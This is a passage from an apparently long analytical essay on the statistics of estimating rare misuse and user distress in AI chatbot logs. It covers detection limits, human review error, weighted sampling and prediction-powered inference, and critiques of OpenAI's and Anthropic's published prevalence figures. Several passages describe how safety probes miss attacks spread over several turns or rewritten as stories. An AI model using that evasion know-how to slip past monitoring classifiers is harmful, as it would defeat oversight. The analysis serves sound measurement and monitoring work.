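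MARLAP handles excess variation in a blank by adding its variance to the Poisson variance. In the earlier example of a laboratory with an expected background of 54 counts, an additional standard deviation of three counts raises the critical level from 14.8 to 15.6. The size of the excess is hard to estimate. Currie calculated that a laboratory needs nearly 50 measurements to detect an excess random error as large as the Poisson error, which would take almost a year for a company that makes one count a week.

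Unlike a radiation counter, which doesn't record which atom produced each count, a log shows which account sent each request, so the company can compute the sum of squares from a single month. It can also count each repeated prompt only once. This removes most of the excess variation but changes what the company measures, because a harmful script that sends 1,000 requests would then count once too.

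### Messages, conversations and users

Counting users limits the effect of bursts, because a user with 50 flags counts once. But it makes the background depend on how much people use the product. At a false positive rate of 0.0001 per message, a harmless user who sends 50 messages a month has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. If people start sending 60 messages a month, that chance rises to about 0.6%, and the number of wrongly flagged users grows by about 20%, even if the classifier and the kinds of prompts stay the same. A company that switched from weekly to monthly reports would see a larger jump.

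Errors are rarely independent, however. At the other extreme, the classifier might wrongly flag every message from certain users and none from anyone else. With the same error rate per message, it would then wrongly flag only 0.01% of users, a fiftieth as many as if errors were independent. The true figure lies between the two, so the company has to measure the error rate per user directly instead of calculating it from the rate per message.

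The same uncertainty affects the benefit of counting only users with at least two flags. If errors are independent, this cuts wrongly flagged users from about 5,000 per million to 12, and still catches more than 99% of harmful users who send five harmful requests, each with an 80% chance of being flagged. But if the same harmless users repeatedly attract false flags, as security researchers might, requiring a second flag removes few of them.

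A probe's error rates can also differ between single messages and conversations. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 6.71% of short harmless security questions but 11.48% of harmless conversations about security. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns. Length alone can greatly increase a probe's error rate. Another of their probes flagged 1.12% of short coding prompts but 82.14% of coding prompts that came with hundreds of thousands of words of program code. That probe scores a prompt by its most suspicious pieces of text, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to make a mistake. If a product's users move from short questions to AI agents that read whole code repositories, error rates measured on the short questions may no longer apply.

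### When the sensitivity is wrong

The company divides by s − f, so a percentage error in the sensitivity s causes a percentage error of about the same size in its estimate of misuse. If its figure for s is 10% too high, the estimate is about 10% too low.

For quantification, this sets a limit of its own. Let φ be the relative standard error of the sensitivity. A relative error of 10% in the result then requires

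L = 10√(B + L + φ²L²)

where L is again the expected net count. The solution agrees with MARLAP's formula for the minimum quantifiable value:

quantification limit = (50/I) × [1 + √(1 + I × B/25)], with I = 1 − 100φ²

When φ is zero, this is the earlier formula. As φ approaches 10%, I approaches zero and the limit grows without bound. For the example log, with the background known exactly, it gives:

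| Relative error in the sensitivity | Quantification limit, net flags | Harmful requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 463 |
| 5% | 438 | 548 |
| 9% | 1,035 | 1,295 |
| 10% or more | none | none |

In the last row, the company cannot measure prevalence to within 10%, however common the misuse is, because the error in the sensitivity alone takes up the full 10%. MARLAP describes the minimum quantifiable value as infinite in this case.

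The sampling error in the sensitivity is easy to reduce. With m harmful test items, the relative error is √[(1 − s)/(s × m)]. For s = 0.8, 25 items give 10% and 100 items give 5%. A less sensitive classifier needs more items. Classifier B, which catches 30% of harmful requests, needs about 233 to reach 10%. The company needs far more harmless requests, about a million, to measure the background.

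Harmful requests in the live log may differ from those in the test set. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful requests in the test but only 40% in the log. The log's 100 harmful requests then produce 40 true flags, and the company, correcting for 80% sensitivity, reports about 50. A test set of 10,000 items would not help, because it would only measure sensitivity on the test more precisely. The actual detection limit is also about 268 harmful requests per million, twice what the company believes.

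Studies have found gaps this large. In the one update that sharply lowered Shire and Kim's false positive rate, sensitivity also fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. One of Kramár and colleagues' simpler probes missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those inside very long prompts. Fomin's main probe correctly classified only 43% of prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, when it had not trained on that set. Reading the model's activity at a different point in the prompt raised this to 65%.

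Laboratories check their methods by adding a known amount of the substance being measured to control samples. In one MARLAP example, a laboratory prepares ten samples at its claimed detection limit and fails to detect the substance in three. If the limit were correct, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so the laboratory concludes that its limit is too low. MARLAP says these samples should resemble the real ones physically and chemically. A company can similarly plant harmful requests among its test items, but only the kinds it has thought of.

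People who misuse a model have a reason to avoid the classifier, and some disguise their requests, for example by embedding them in a story. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe caught 91% of plainly worded short attacks but only 58% of those another model had rewritten as narratives. If the share of disguised requests rose from 20% to 60%, the probe's overall sensitivity would fall from about 85% to 71%. A company that kept using the old sensitivity figure would report a 16% fall in misuse even though misuse had not changed. This could easily happen after a crackdown, when users have just learned what gets them caught.

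When sensitivity varies from sample to sample, MARLAP advises laboratories to use a low value, such as the 5th percentile, to calculate the detection limit. For this probe, a cautious company would use a sensitivity of 58%, which would give a higher limit. If it had test items for both plain and disguised requests, it could also publish a separate limit for each, which would be more informative.

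Choosing a cautious value does not help with misuse that the classifier never flags. Its sensitivity to those requests is zero, or no higher than its false positive rate, so they add nothing to the net count however many there are. The formula therefore gives no detection limit for them, and a company's estimate covers only the kinds of misuse that its classifier can recognize. To find other kinds, someone has to read requests that the classifier did not flag.

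## What human review of a sample changes

The limits so far come from subtracting a background count that the company cannot know exactly. The company can avoid this subtraction by having people read a sample of the flagged requests and decide which are harmful.

Suppose a log holds 100 million requests and the classifier flags 100,000 of them. Reviewers read 2,000 random flagged requests and find 40 harmful ones, or 2%. If the same share of all flagged requests is harmful, the classifier caught about 2,000 harmful requests, or 20 per million. The 95% margin of error is 31% of that estimate, so the true figure is probably between 14 and 26 per million. With this flag rate and a 5% bound on the background, counting flags alone could not reliably detect harmful requests rarer than about 125 per million.

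Review works better because it measures precision in the log itself. If a news story prompts thousands of harmless questions that the classifier flags, they also appear in the reviewers' sample and lower the share found harmful. The remaining uncertainty depends almost entirely on how many harmful requests the reviewers find. Finding 40 gives a relative standard error of about 16%, and reaching Currie's 10% would take about 4,900 reviews. For detection alone, one harmful request is enough if reviewers never make mistakes. Reviewers who read 2,000 flagged requests have a 95% chance of finding at least one if the classifier has caught as few as 1.5 per million.

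The classifier still saves reviewers a lot of work. If it catches 80% of harmful requests, the log contains 25 per million, and reviewers would have to read 1.6 million random requests to find 40 harmful ones. A stricter classifier saves even more work. Classifier B, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.00001, would flag only about 1,750 requests in this log, 750 of them harmful. Reviewers could read every flagged request, but the classifier would miss the other 1,750 harmful requests.

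Reviewers have to read a random sample of the flagged requests. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what human labels prove without assumptions about the unread items. Without such assumptions, the labels in the example prove only that at least 40 of the 100 million requests are harmful and at least 1,960 are not. Random selection justifies extending the 2% rate to the other 98,000 flagged requests. If reviewers instead read the highest-scoring requests, or those that other users had reported, the 2% would apply only to what they read.

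### Reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless requests they read, about 20 of the 40 confirmations would be false, because nearly all of the 2,000 flagged requests are harmless. The estimate then falls from 20 to 10 per million, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 even if the company knows the error rate exactly. At a 2% error rate, mistakes could account for all 40 confirmations.

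After review, the background consists of harmless requests that both the classifier and the reviewers wrongly judge harmful, and the earlier formulas still apply. The combined false positive rate is the classifier's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate on requests that it wrongly flagged, here 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 per million. If a company knew this background to within 5%, the floor would be 1.25 harmful requests per million, a hundred times lower than for flags alone. But a company is unlikely to know its reviewers' error rate that well. If it knows the background only to within 50%, the floor is 12.5 per million.

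The company can measure this error rate by mixing requests it knows are harmless into the reviewers' queue. At an error rate of 1%, a 50% bound takes about 11 false confirmations, or 1,100 such requests, and a 5% bound takes about 108,000 requests. These requests also need to be as hard to judge as the ones the classifier wrongly flags, because a reviewer who never misjudges a recipe may still misjudge a security researcher's question.

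A reviewer's error rate can exceed 1%. Dobi and colleagues compared several ways of labeling Pinterest content with experts' labels. In one policy area, some language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's. Since no rate can be below zero, the reviewer must have wrongly confirmed at least about 2.7% of the harmless items. In the example, that rate would produce 54 false confirmations, more than the 40 that the reviewers reported. The error rate on flagged chatbot requests could be different.

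Having several people read each item removes only some of the false positives. In the same policy area, a majority vote of three reviewers lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 points, which leaves at least 0.8%. A single-reviewer rate of 2.7% would have fallen to about 0.2% if the reviewers had made their mistakes independently, so they evidently tended to misjudge the same items. Rereading the 40 confirmed requests takes little effort and will catch lapses of attention, but it will not settle cases where the policy is unclear. Experts can disagree about those cases too, as clinicians did in a study by OpenAI.

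Some studies do not measure reviewer error. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to classify British police incident logs. The models were oversensitive, which their output alone did not reveal, so the study used human review to correct its estimates for the full set of logs. A single reviewer did this work, with no formal test of whether a second would agree. The study notes that any estimate based on interpretive labeling at scale shares this limitation. Reviewers can disagree in any such work, but having a second person review a few hundred records would have shown how much they disagreed here.

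Reading every flagged request would not remove reviewer error, just as testing everyone does not remove the test's errors in the formula from Ge and colleagues. If reviewers read all 100,000 flagged requests, an error rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false confirmations, with a standard deviation of about 31. Uncertainty about the error rate is a larger problem than this random variation, because a rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 false confirmations.

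### Harmful requests that the classifier missed

To find the harmful requests that the classifier missed, people have to read unflagged ones, almost all of which are harmless.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. The company can then say with 95% confidence that the harmful share of unflagged requests is below 3/n, where n is the number of requests read. This is the *rule of three*, which also applies to a test that produces no false flags. For 10,000 requests the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million, which is fifteen times the 20 per million found among the flagged requests.

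Lowering the bound to 20 per million would require reviewing 150,000 requests and finding none harmful. At a minute each, this is 2,500 hours of reading, more than a year's work for one person. That result would still show only that the classifier catches at least about half of the harmful requests. Showing that it catches at least 80% would require reviewing 600,000 requests and again finding none harmful. If the classifier actually misses 5 per million, reviewers have a better than even chance of finding at least one missed request in a sample of 150,000, and finding one raises the bound to about 32 per million.

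Reviewers' mistakes matter even more here. If reviewers wrongly confirmed just one in 10,000 harmless requests as harmful, they would report about 15 false cases in a sample of 150,000 unflagged requests. At a rate of 5 harmful requests per million, the sample would contain fewer than one real case on average. Someone would have to check each of the 15 carefully.

A small sample can also make the classifier look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this problem for document searches, where "recall" is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Reviewers who read only a few of the documents left behind may find nothing relevant, which suggests that the search missed nothing. The paper points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems an incentive to read fewer documents. A company that reports the upper bound instead of the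 estimate avoids this incentive, because reading fewer requests raises the bound.

To estimate the rate of all harmful requests, which in the example is 25 per million including the 5 that the classifier misses, a company has to divide its reviews between flagged and unflagged requests. The variance is lowest when the number of reviews in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, 94% of the reviews should then go to unflagged requests, even though they contain only a fifth of the harmful ones. Each harmful request found there represents a very large number of unread requests, so finding one more or one fewer by chance changes the estimate a lot. A relative standard error of 10% would take about 900,000 reviews, compared with four million for a simple random sample.

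Few companies will read 900,000 requests to estimate one kind of misuse. It is more realistic to review the flagged requests and divide the rate of confirmed harmful ones by the sensitivity measured on a test set, which turns 20 per million into 25. This again assumes that the test requests resemble the live ones. If the company doubts that they do, it can report the 20 per million as the harmful requests its classifier caught and make no claim about the rest.

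### Weighted sampling

Most classifiers give each request a score, and a request just below the threshold is much more likely to be harmful than one with a score near zero. A company can therefore give every unflagged request some chance of human review, with a higher chance for higher scores, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

If request i has a chance pᵢ of selection, each harmful request that reviewers find counts as 1/pᵢ requests:

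estimated π = (1/N) × sum of 1/pᵢ over the harmful requests found

On average this gives the right answer. A harmful request with a one-in-20 chance of selection is missing from 19 out of 20 samples and counts as 20 in the other. The scores affect only who gets read, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a log of one million requests, the calculation might look like this:

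| Score | Requests | Chance of selection | Requests read | Harmful requests found | Estimated harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 40 | 80 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Low | 979,000 | 1 in 979 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,500 | 41 | 100 |

A simple random sample of 2,500 requests from this log would usually contain no harmful requests at all.

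The estimate is least reliable for low-scoring requests. Suppose the log contains 80 harmful requests with high scores, 15 with middle scores and 5 with low scores. In about one sample in 200, reviewers will read one of those 5, which will add 979 to the estimate. In the other 199 samples they find none of them, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 21. The true standard error is about 72, because it includes the rare samples in which the estimate jumps. Weighted sampling makes better use of each review, but reviewers still have to read many very low-scoring requests to learn how many are harmful.

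### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling for its daily estimates, as Dobi and colleagues describe. The estimates count views, so an item that a million people saw counts for more than one that ten people saw. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to C × (r + ε), where C is its number of views, r is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item eligible. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. After weighting, the views cancel, and the estimate simplifies to

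prevalence = [sum of 1/(r + ε) over violating items drawn] / [sum of 1/(r + ε) over all items drawn]

In one year of production, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items per label as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated relying more or less heavily on the scores. With 10,000 labels, using the scores narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. When they raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with unchanged scores because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the simulated scores became much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%.

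A language model labels the sampled items. Given each item's images and text and a description of the policy, it returns a decision, a reason and a confidence level. This costs about 95% less per label than human review and makes daily estimates possible. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with those of experts and with a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to people and periodically repeats the expert comparison. When an estimate changes suspiciously, the system labels the same items again, and experts check the ones that most affected the estimate.

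Single models often missed violations that a trained reviewer caught. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 points below the reviewer's, and GPT-5.4's was 8 points below. A majority vote of three model labels came within 1.8 points of a single reviewer's F1 score in one area and within 0.6 points in another. This is good evidence that a three-model vote can replace one reviewer for this purpose, although a vote of three people still did better than both.

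Pinterest does not publish its violation rates, but its other figures imply a rough minimum for one policy area. It labels about 100,000 items a day for that area and can detect a weekly change of 6.5%. By its formulas, detecting a change that small requires at least about 530 violating items in each day's sample. The scores made violations 11.4 times as common in the sample as among all views, so violations must account for at least about one view in 2,000.

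The misuse in the example is about twenty times rarer, at 25 per million. The same number of labels and the same improvement from scores would yield about 28 harmful requests a day, so the relative standard error would be about 19% at best. But a language model with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also produce about 100 false labels a day. These errors bring back the background problem, so a company would need people to read everything the model labels harmful, which is a manageable 130 or so requests a day.

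### Combining human labels with the classifier's

Other methods start from a random sample that people have labeled and use the classifier's flags on the whole log to make the estimate more precise. One is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that grade other models' answers. If people read m random requests, the PPI estimate is

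flag rate in the log − (false flags − missed harmful requests) / m

where the second term counts the classifier's errors in the human-labeled sample. The company does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the flags only for an adjustment:

harmful share of the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample)

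If the sample contains too few flagged requests by chance, the adjustment raises the estimate. The multiplier λ sets how much the estimate relies on the flags. Chen and colleagues show that, with the best λ and enough data, the estimate is as precise as any method can achieve for yes-or-no labels under their assumptions. They also prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

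Neither refinement helps much when misuse is rare. The table applies their formulas to the example log, where the true prevalence is 25 per million, assuming that reviewers label 10,000 requests without mistakes.

| Method | Standard error, per million |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, error rates from a random sample | 392 |
| PPI, random sample | 314 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 50 |
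| PPI++, random sample | 49.6 |
| Best division between flagged and unflagged requests | 24 |
| Flagged requests only, sensitivity from a test set (5% error) | 2 |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the classifier. The classifier disagrees with the reviewers on about one request in 1,000, while only one in 40,000 is harmful, so correcting its errors adds far more noise than its flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.02, which gives the flags almost no weight. This lowers the variance by approximately the sensitivity times the precision, here 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6%. The flags are much more useful for choosing which requests people should read. The last row is much lower because its method uses a sensitivity figure from outside the log, and the estimate would be badly wrong if that figure were wrong.

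Choi and colleagues study when using a language model as a checker reduces the number of human labels needed. They compare having reviewers check a random sample of answers with having them measure the error rates of a model that then checks every answer. On a set of text questions, the second method needed fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a checking model with a checked one, and on questions with images it never did. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 checking a small Llama model, reduced the labels needed by a factor of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when checking GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample.

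These comparisons exclude the cost of running the checking model. With that cost included, each of the six successful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairings. The comparisons also exclude the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the model on, which is small when both are common. In the example log, reviewers would have to read four million random requests to find 100 harmful ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring the classifier's error rates would take about 60 times as many human labels as reading random requests. This changes if the company can get verified harmless requests without anyone reading them, as in the earlier calculations for large test sets.

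### What the corrections assume about people

All of these methods correct the model toward the human labels, so their estimates are only as accurate as those labels. Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that people label a random part of the same data. Shen and colleagues call their small human-labeled set a gold standard. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree, or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. It also shows that PPI, unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, can be biased when the labeled data contain a different share of correct answers than the data under study.

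Indeed is more cautious about its reviewers, warning that human labels may contain errors and that subjective tasks may need several reviewers. Its correction used about 100 human-reviewed records to adjust labels on about 4,000, and the 95% interval ran from 47.9% to 85.3%. That was precise enough to choose between two projects but would be of little use for a published rate.

A few mistaken human labels hardly matter when the true rate is as high as Indeed's, but they can distort the estimate badly when misuse is rare. If reviewers wrongly confirm one harmless request in 10,000, every method that relies on a random human-labeled sample will converge on about 125 harmful requests per million instead of 25. More labels would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. Reviewing flagged requests is much less sensitive to such mistakes because reviewers see only one request in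 1,000, so even a 1% error rate adds just 10 per million.

A company comparing misuse of two AI models can also reach the wrong conclusion if it measures its classifier's error rates on only one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured how well a language model, Mistral Large, could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. On biology questions, this difference was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the paper's case study, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations with a large enough gap between the two models' values, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one. The company could avoid sharing the classifier's error rates by reviewing separate samples of flagged requests from each model, but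 it would still have to check that the reviewers treat both models alike.

### Privacy

Human reviewers also have to read what people wrote to a chatbot, and nearly all of those people did nothing wrong. In the example, reviewers read 49 harmless flagged requests for each harmful one they find. They would read about 40,000 if they sampled all requests at random, and about 200,000 if they sampled only unflagged ones. So the reviews that would reveal the most about missed misuse would also be the most intrusive.

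Pinterest has an easier task, because it labels content that other users have already seen. Dobi and colleagues say that its labeling system receives content and metadata but no user identities, and that the company restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. The language model does most of the reading, which also reduces people's exposure to harmful material. Trained reviewers check selected items, with safeguards for their wellbeing. A chatbot company can adopt the same measures, but removing a name does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their job, illness or family.

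Asking users for permission protects them better but can bias the estimate. People who use a model to write scams have good reason to refuse. If half of ordinary users agreed and only a tenth of harmful users did, a prevalence of 25 per million would look like 5 per million among those who agreed, even with perfect reviewers. The company could not correct this without knowing how often harmful users refuse. Contracts that keep some customers' requests out of the log have a similar effect, because the estimate does not cover those customers.

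Deleting logs quickly also limits what a company can check later. Pinterest sometimes relabels old content after a policy change so that it can compare periods under the same definition. A company that has deleted the requests can't do this. Unless it applied both definitions to the same requests before the switch, a rise in its published rate may only reflect a broader definition of misuse.

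## What published rates can support

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*), so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

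Counting conversations that show distress raises the same problem as counting misuse. OpenAI warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that its estimates may change materially. In a footnote, it acknowledges the base-rate problem and says that the system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

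The post does not include the classifier's false positive rate, its sensitivity, or the number of messages OpenAI analyzed. OpenAI may well have measured the error rates without publishing them. Readers can still work out how accurate the classifier would have to be.

### The error rates that OpenAI's estimates require

With hundreds of millions of users, random variation hardly matters, and the floor from the earlier formula decides what OpenAI can detect. A prevalence π is above the floor only if

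f < πs / (2ξ + π)

where ξ is again the relative bound on the background. For a sensitivity of 0.8, this gives:

| OpenAI's estimate | Highest f, if known to within 5% | Highest f, if known to within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages | 0.080% | 0.013% |
| Emotional attachment, 0.03% of messages | 0.24% | 0.040% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.05% of messages | 0.40% | 0.067% |
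| Psychosis or mania, 0.07% of users | 0.56% | 0.093% |
| Suicidal planning, 0.15% of users | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The limits for users are harder to meet than they look because they apply to the error rate per user. That rate is higher than the rate per message, since a user's false flags accumulate across their messages.

To detect signs of psychosis in one message in 10,000 by counting flags, OpenAI would need a false positive rate below 0.08% if it knew that rate to within 5%, or below 0.013% if it knew the rate only to within 30%. Of the two Anthropic blocking systems described above, the later one flagged 0.05% of live traffic, so it would meet the 0.08% requirement but might not meet the 0.013% one. The earlier one flagged 0.38% and would meet neither. Both systems screened for help with weapons, which is probably easier to recognize than mania.

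A classifier with a lower false positive rate would also need far fewer test messages. Measuring a rate of 0.08% to within 5% of its value takes about 1.4 million harmless messages, while measuring a rate of 0.013% to within 30% takes only about 230,000. Either measurement would be just precise enough to detect harmful requests at a rate of one message in 10,000.

To keep the background error within a tenth of its 0.01% estimate, OpenAI would need a false positive rate below 0.016% with the 5% bound, or below 0.003% with the 30% bound. It does not claim that precision. "Around 0.01%" could be rounded from any value between 0.005% and 0.015%, a threefold range.

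### Flags, corrected flags or reviewed cases

The reliability of the 0.01% figure also depends on how OpenAI arrived at it, which the post does not explain. If it is the raw share of messages that the classifier flagged, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.01%, because the flagged messages include every false positive. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.8, the true share would then be between zero and 0.0125%. If half the flags were false, it would be about 0.006%.

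The post doesn't specify whether OpenAI subtracted an estimated background or had people review a random sample of the flagged messages. If it subtracted a background, its classifier could have a much higher false positive rate, and the requirements in the table would apply. If people reviewed a sample, the estimate would depend mainly on how often they were wrong.

The suicide figures for users and messages also use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05%, also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of distress, so adding the percentages for each kind would count those people more than once.

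OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether the user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so their agreement rate can't be used to estimate the error rates behind the 0.07% or the 0.01%. It does suggest that OpenAI would have trouble finding labels that everyone accepts as correct.

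OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, also concerns responses. After an update, OpenAI's automatic graders rated 93% of the model's responses to a set of difficult mental health cases as acceptable, up from 27%. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

The improvement OpenAI reports in live use is easier to interpret. It estimates that the update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If the grader wrongly faults the same share of good responses before and after the update, those false positives remain in the later count, so they make up at most 35% of the earlier one. The true improvement is then at least 65%. A large fall can therefore limit how high the false positive rate could be, even when that rate is unpublished.

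Comparing the two versions works only if the grader is equally strict with both. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the new version may have learned to write responses that the grader scores highly. A human comparison found smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%, but it used an older baseline model and different conversations.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

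*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) gives far more detail about its methods. The researchers started with 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

Three of the scales concern ways an AI might distort a user's judgment. In a severe case of *reality distortion*, Claude might confirm a delusion. In *value judgment distortion*, the user hands moral judgments to Claude, and in *action distortion*, the user hands over personal decisions or has Claude write the messages that carry them out. The ratings describe potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

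Anthropic summarizes the severe rates as one in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion (roughly 1,140 conversations), one in 2,100 for value judgment distortion (roughly 710) and one in 6,000 for action distortion (roughly 250). The study's confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. The interval for action distortion runs from about one in 5,300 to one in 6,800, which would be a good measurement if Opus made no mistakes.

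A low error rate could account for nearly all of the severe ratings. Opus rated 110,233 conversations, so if it wrongly rated 1% of them severe for reality distortion, those errors would produce nearly all of the 1,140 severe ratings in that category. For action distortion, an error rate of 0.23% would produce all 250 severe ratings.

### What 96% agreement measured

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which covered the three distortions and four related conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Of the 350 pairs of ratings, 260 (74.3%) matched exactly, 77 were one level apart, and 13 were further apart. Opus was therefore within one level of the person in 96.3% of cases, which the study's main text reports as over 95%.

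Agreement within one level is a very lenient test for a study of rare, severe cases. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe ones. If the reported rates are right, it would score over 99.9% for reality distortion on the full log without finding any severe cases.

The measure also counts a confusion between "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and that is the mistake most likely to distort the severe rate. Anthropic gives approximate rates for moderate cases as well, and they are much more common:

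| | Severe ratings | Moderate ratings | Share of moderate cases that Opus would have to overrate to produce every severe rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1,140 | 6,100 | 16% |
| Value judgment distortion | 710 | 7,100 | 9% |
| Action distortion | 250 | 13,300 | 2% |

If Opus rated one in 50 moderate cases of action distortion as severe, those errors alone would account for the reported rate of one in 6,000. An error rate of 2% is plausible, because Opus and the human rater differed by exactly one level in 22% of all ratings on the human-rated set. But the 22% covers every pair of neighboring levels and includes both overrating and underrating, so it doesn't show how often Opus overrated moderate cases.

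Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out. Even if Opus gave no false severe ratings on one of the scales, by the rule of three its false rate could still be as high as 6%, and the true limit would be higher because some of the 50 conversations really were severe. At 6%, Opus would produce about 6,600 false severe ratings in the conversations it read, many times the number of severe ratings it reported on any of the three distortion scales.

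The 50 conversations also came from a different source. They were in English, and users had submitted them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives Anthropic permission to read them. In a separate check, the screening model passed 21.6% of such conversations to the next stage, compared with 7.35% in the main log. Feedback conversations are evidently about three times as likely to contain relevant material as ordinary ones, and the material is probably of a different kind.

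The researchers oversampled conversations that an early version of the classifier had rated severe, which was sensible because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. They could therefore have reported the more useful figure, the share of severe ratings that the human confirmed. They could get a better estimate with little effort by reading 200 random severe-rated conversations from the feedback data. If the reader confirmed 80% of the ratings, the standard error would be under three percentage points. The estimate would still come from feedback data, but it would test the boundary on which the published rates depend.

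### The screening model

The screening step introduces a smaller error. The researchers ran both models on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one distortion scale. If it removed the same share of severe cases from the main log, the rate for reality distortion would rise from 0.076% to 0.086%. This test compares one model with another, so it does not reveal cases that both missed.

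Screening probably also reduces false positives, though the researchers did not formally evaluate this. Opus received only 7.35% of the log, so if it wrongly labeled 0.5% of those conversations severe, the rate for the whole log would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points.

The screener also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude should not help such users achieve their goals. The study therefore does not measure how often people use Claude for crime, although it is one of the largest published analyses of an AI company's own traffic.

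### Signs of actual harm

Some users later wrote that they had acted on Claude's advice or regretted a message it had drafted. The researchers call this *actualized* distortion. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). They refined the classifiers used to detect it until the results agreed with human judgments on "a handful of positive examples".

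The researchers argue that finding few spurious results in the larger data set is reasonable evidence of a low false positive rate, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many. If a search returns few flags, the false positive rate must be low in absolute terms. But the true rate of harmful requests is also very low, and the two rates could still be equal. Even if five flagged conversations all proved genuine, the classifier's underlying share of genuine flags could be as low as 55%. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers used the same examples to adjust the classifier.

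### What the study can show

The researchers write that their approach "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates" and describe it as a broad view of how people and models behave. That description is fair, and it applies most to the study's "one in 6,000" figure.

The claim that severe reality distortion occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations is easier to defend, because false positives can only inflate the observed rate. It could still be wrong if the classifiers miss too many severe cases. With an observed rate of 0.076% and no false positives, the two models together must catch at least 76% of severe cases for the claim to hold. If the screener keeps 88% of severe cases, Opus must recognize at least 86% of the ones it receives.

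Comparisons within the study are also more reliable than the rates of severe distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. False ratings would have to be very common in the first group to explain that gap, although emotional conversations probably do attract more false ratings.

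Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using over 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample. A change of classifier cannot explain the rise, because the researchers used the same classifiers for every month. A shift toward more personal topics could explain some of it, but the rates also rose within the topics with the highest risk. The researchers also could not rule out that different kinds of people began to send feedback.

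### Cyberattacks, weapons and fraud

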